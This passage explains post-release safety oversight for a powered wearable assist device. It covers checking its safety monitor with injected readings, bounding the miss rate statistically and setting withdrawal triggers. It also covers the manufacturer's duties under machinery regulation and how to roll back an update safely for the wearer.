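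Device A can check the monitor by feeding it a false dangerous reading each day while the wearer is seated and the motor is off. Engineers can also review a sample of recorded events. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) uses a small number of such delayed checks to calculate an upper bound on a system's current risk. If Device A's engineers review 300 randomly chosen events in which the monitor should have tripped, and find that it tripped every time, they can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%. They have to find those events with the second sensor, because the monitor's log leaves out the events it missed.

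The manufacturer should set the conditions for withdrawing an update before releasing it. A single failed monitor check, dangerous command that passed the envelope, or fall during a fallback should be enough. Falls are too rare to wait for a statistical trend. At one fall in ten years per wearer, 100 wearers would have about ten a year. Takeovers are more frequent, so they give an earlier warning. At one every 35 days per device, the same group would have about 40 in two weeks, and a rise to 80 would be hard to explain by chance.

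For the hiker's knee, the law requires some of this. Under the machinery regulation, a manufacturer with reason to believe that a product does not comply must immediately correct it, withdraw it from the supply chain or recall it from users. If the product also endangers people, the manufacturer must inform the national authorities at once. The manufacturer must also keep a register of complaints where necessary.

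Restoring the previous policy is usually the quickest correction, but it changes how the device feels to someone who has adapted to the update. Device A should switch only while the wearer is seated, notify them that its timing has changed, and start with reduced assistance if they can stand safely without full assistance. A wearer who needs full assistance should have another person beside them for the first few steps.
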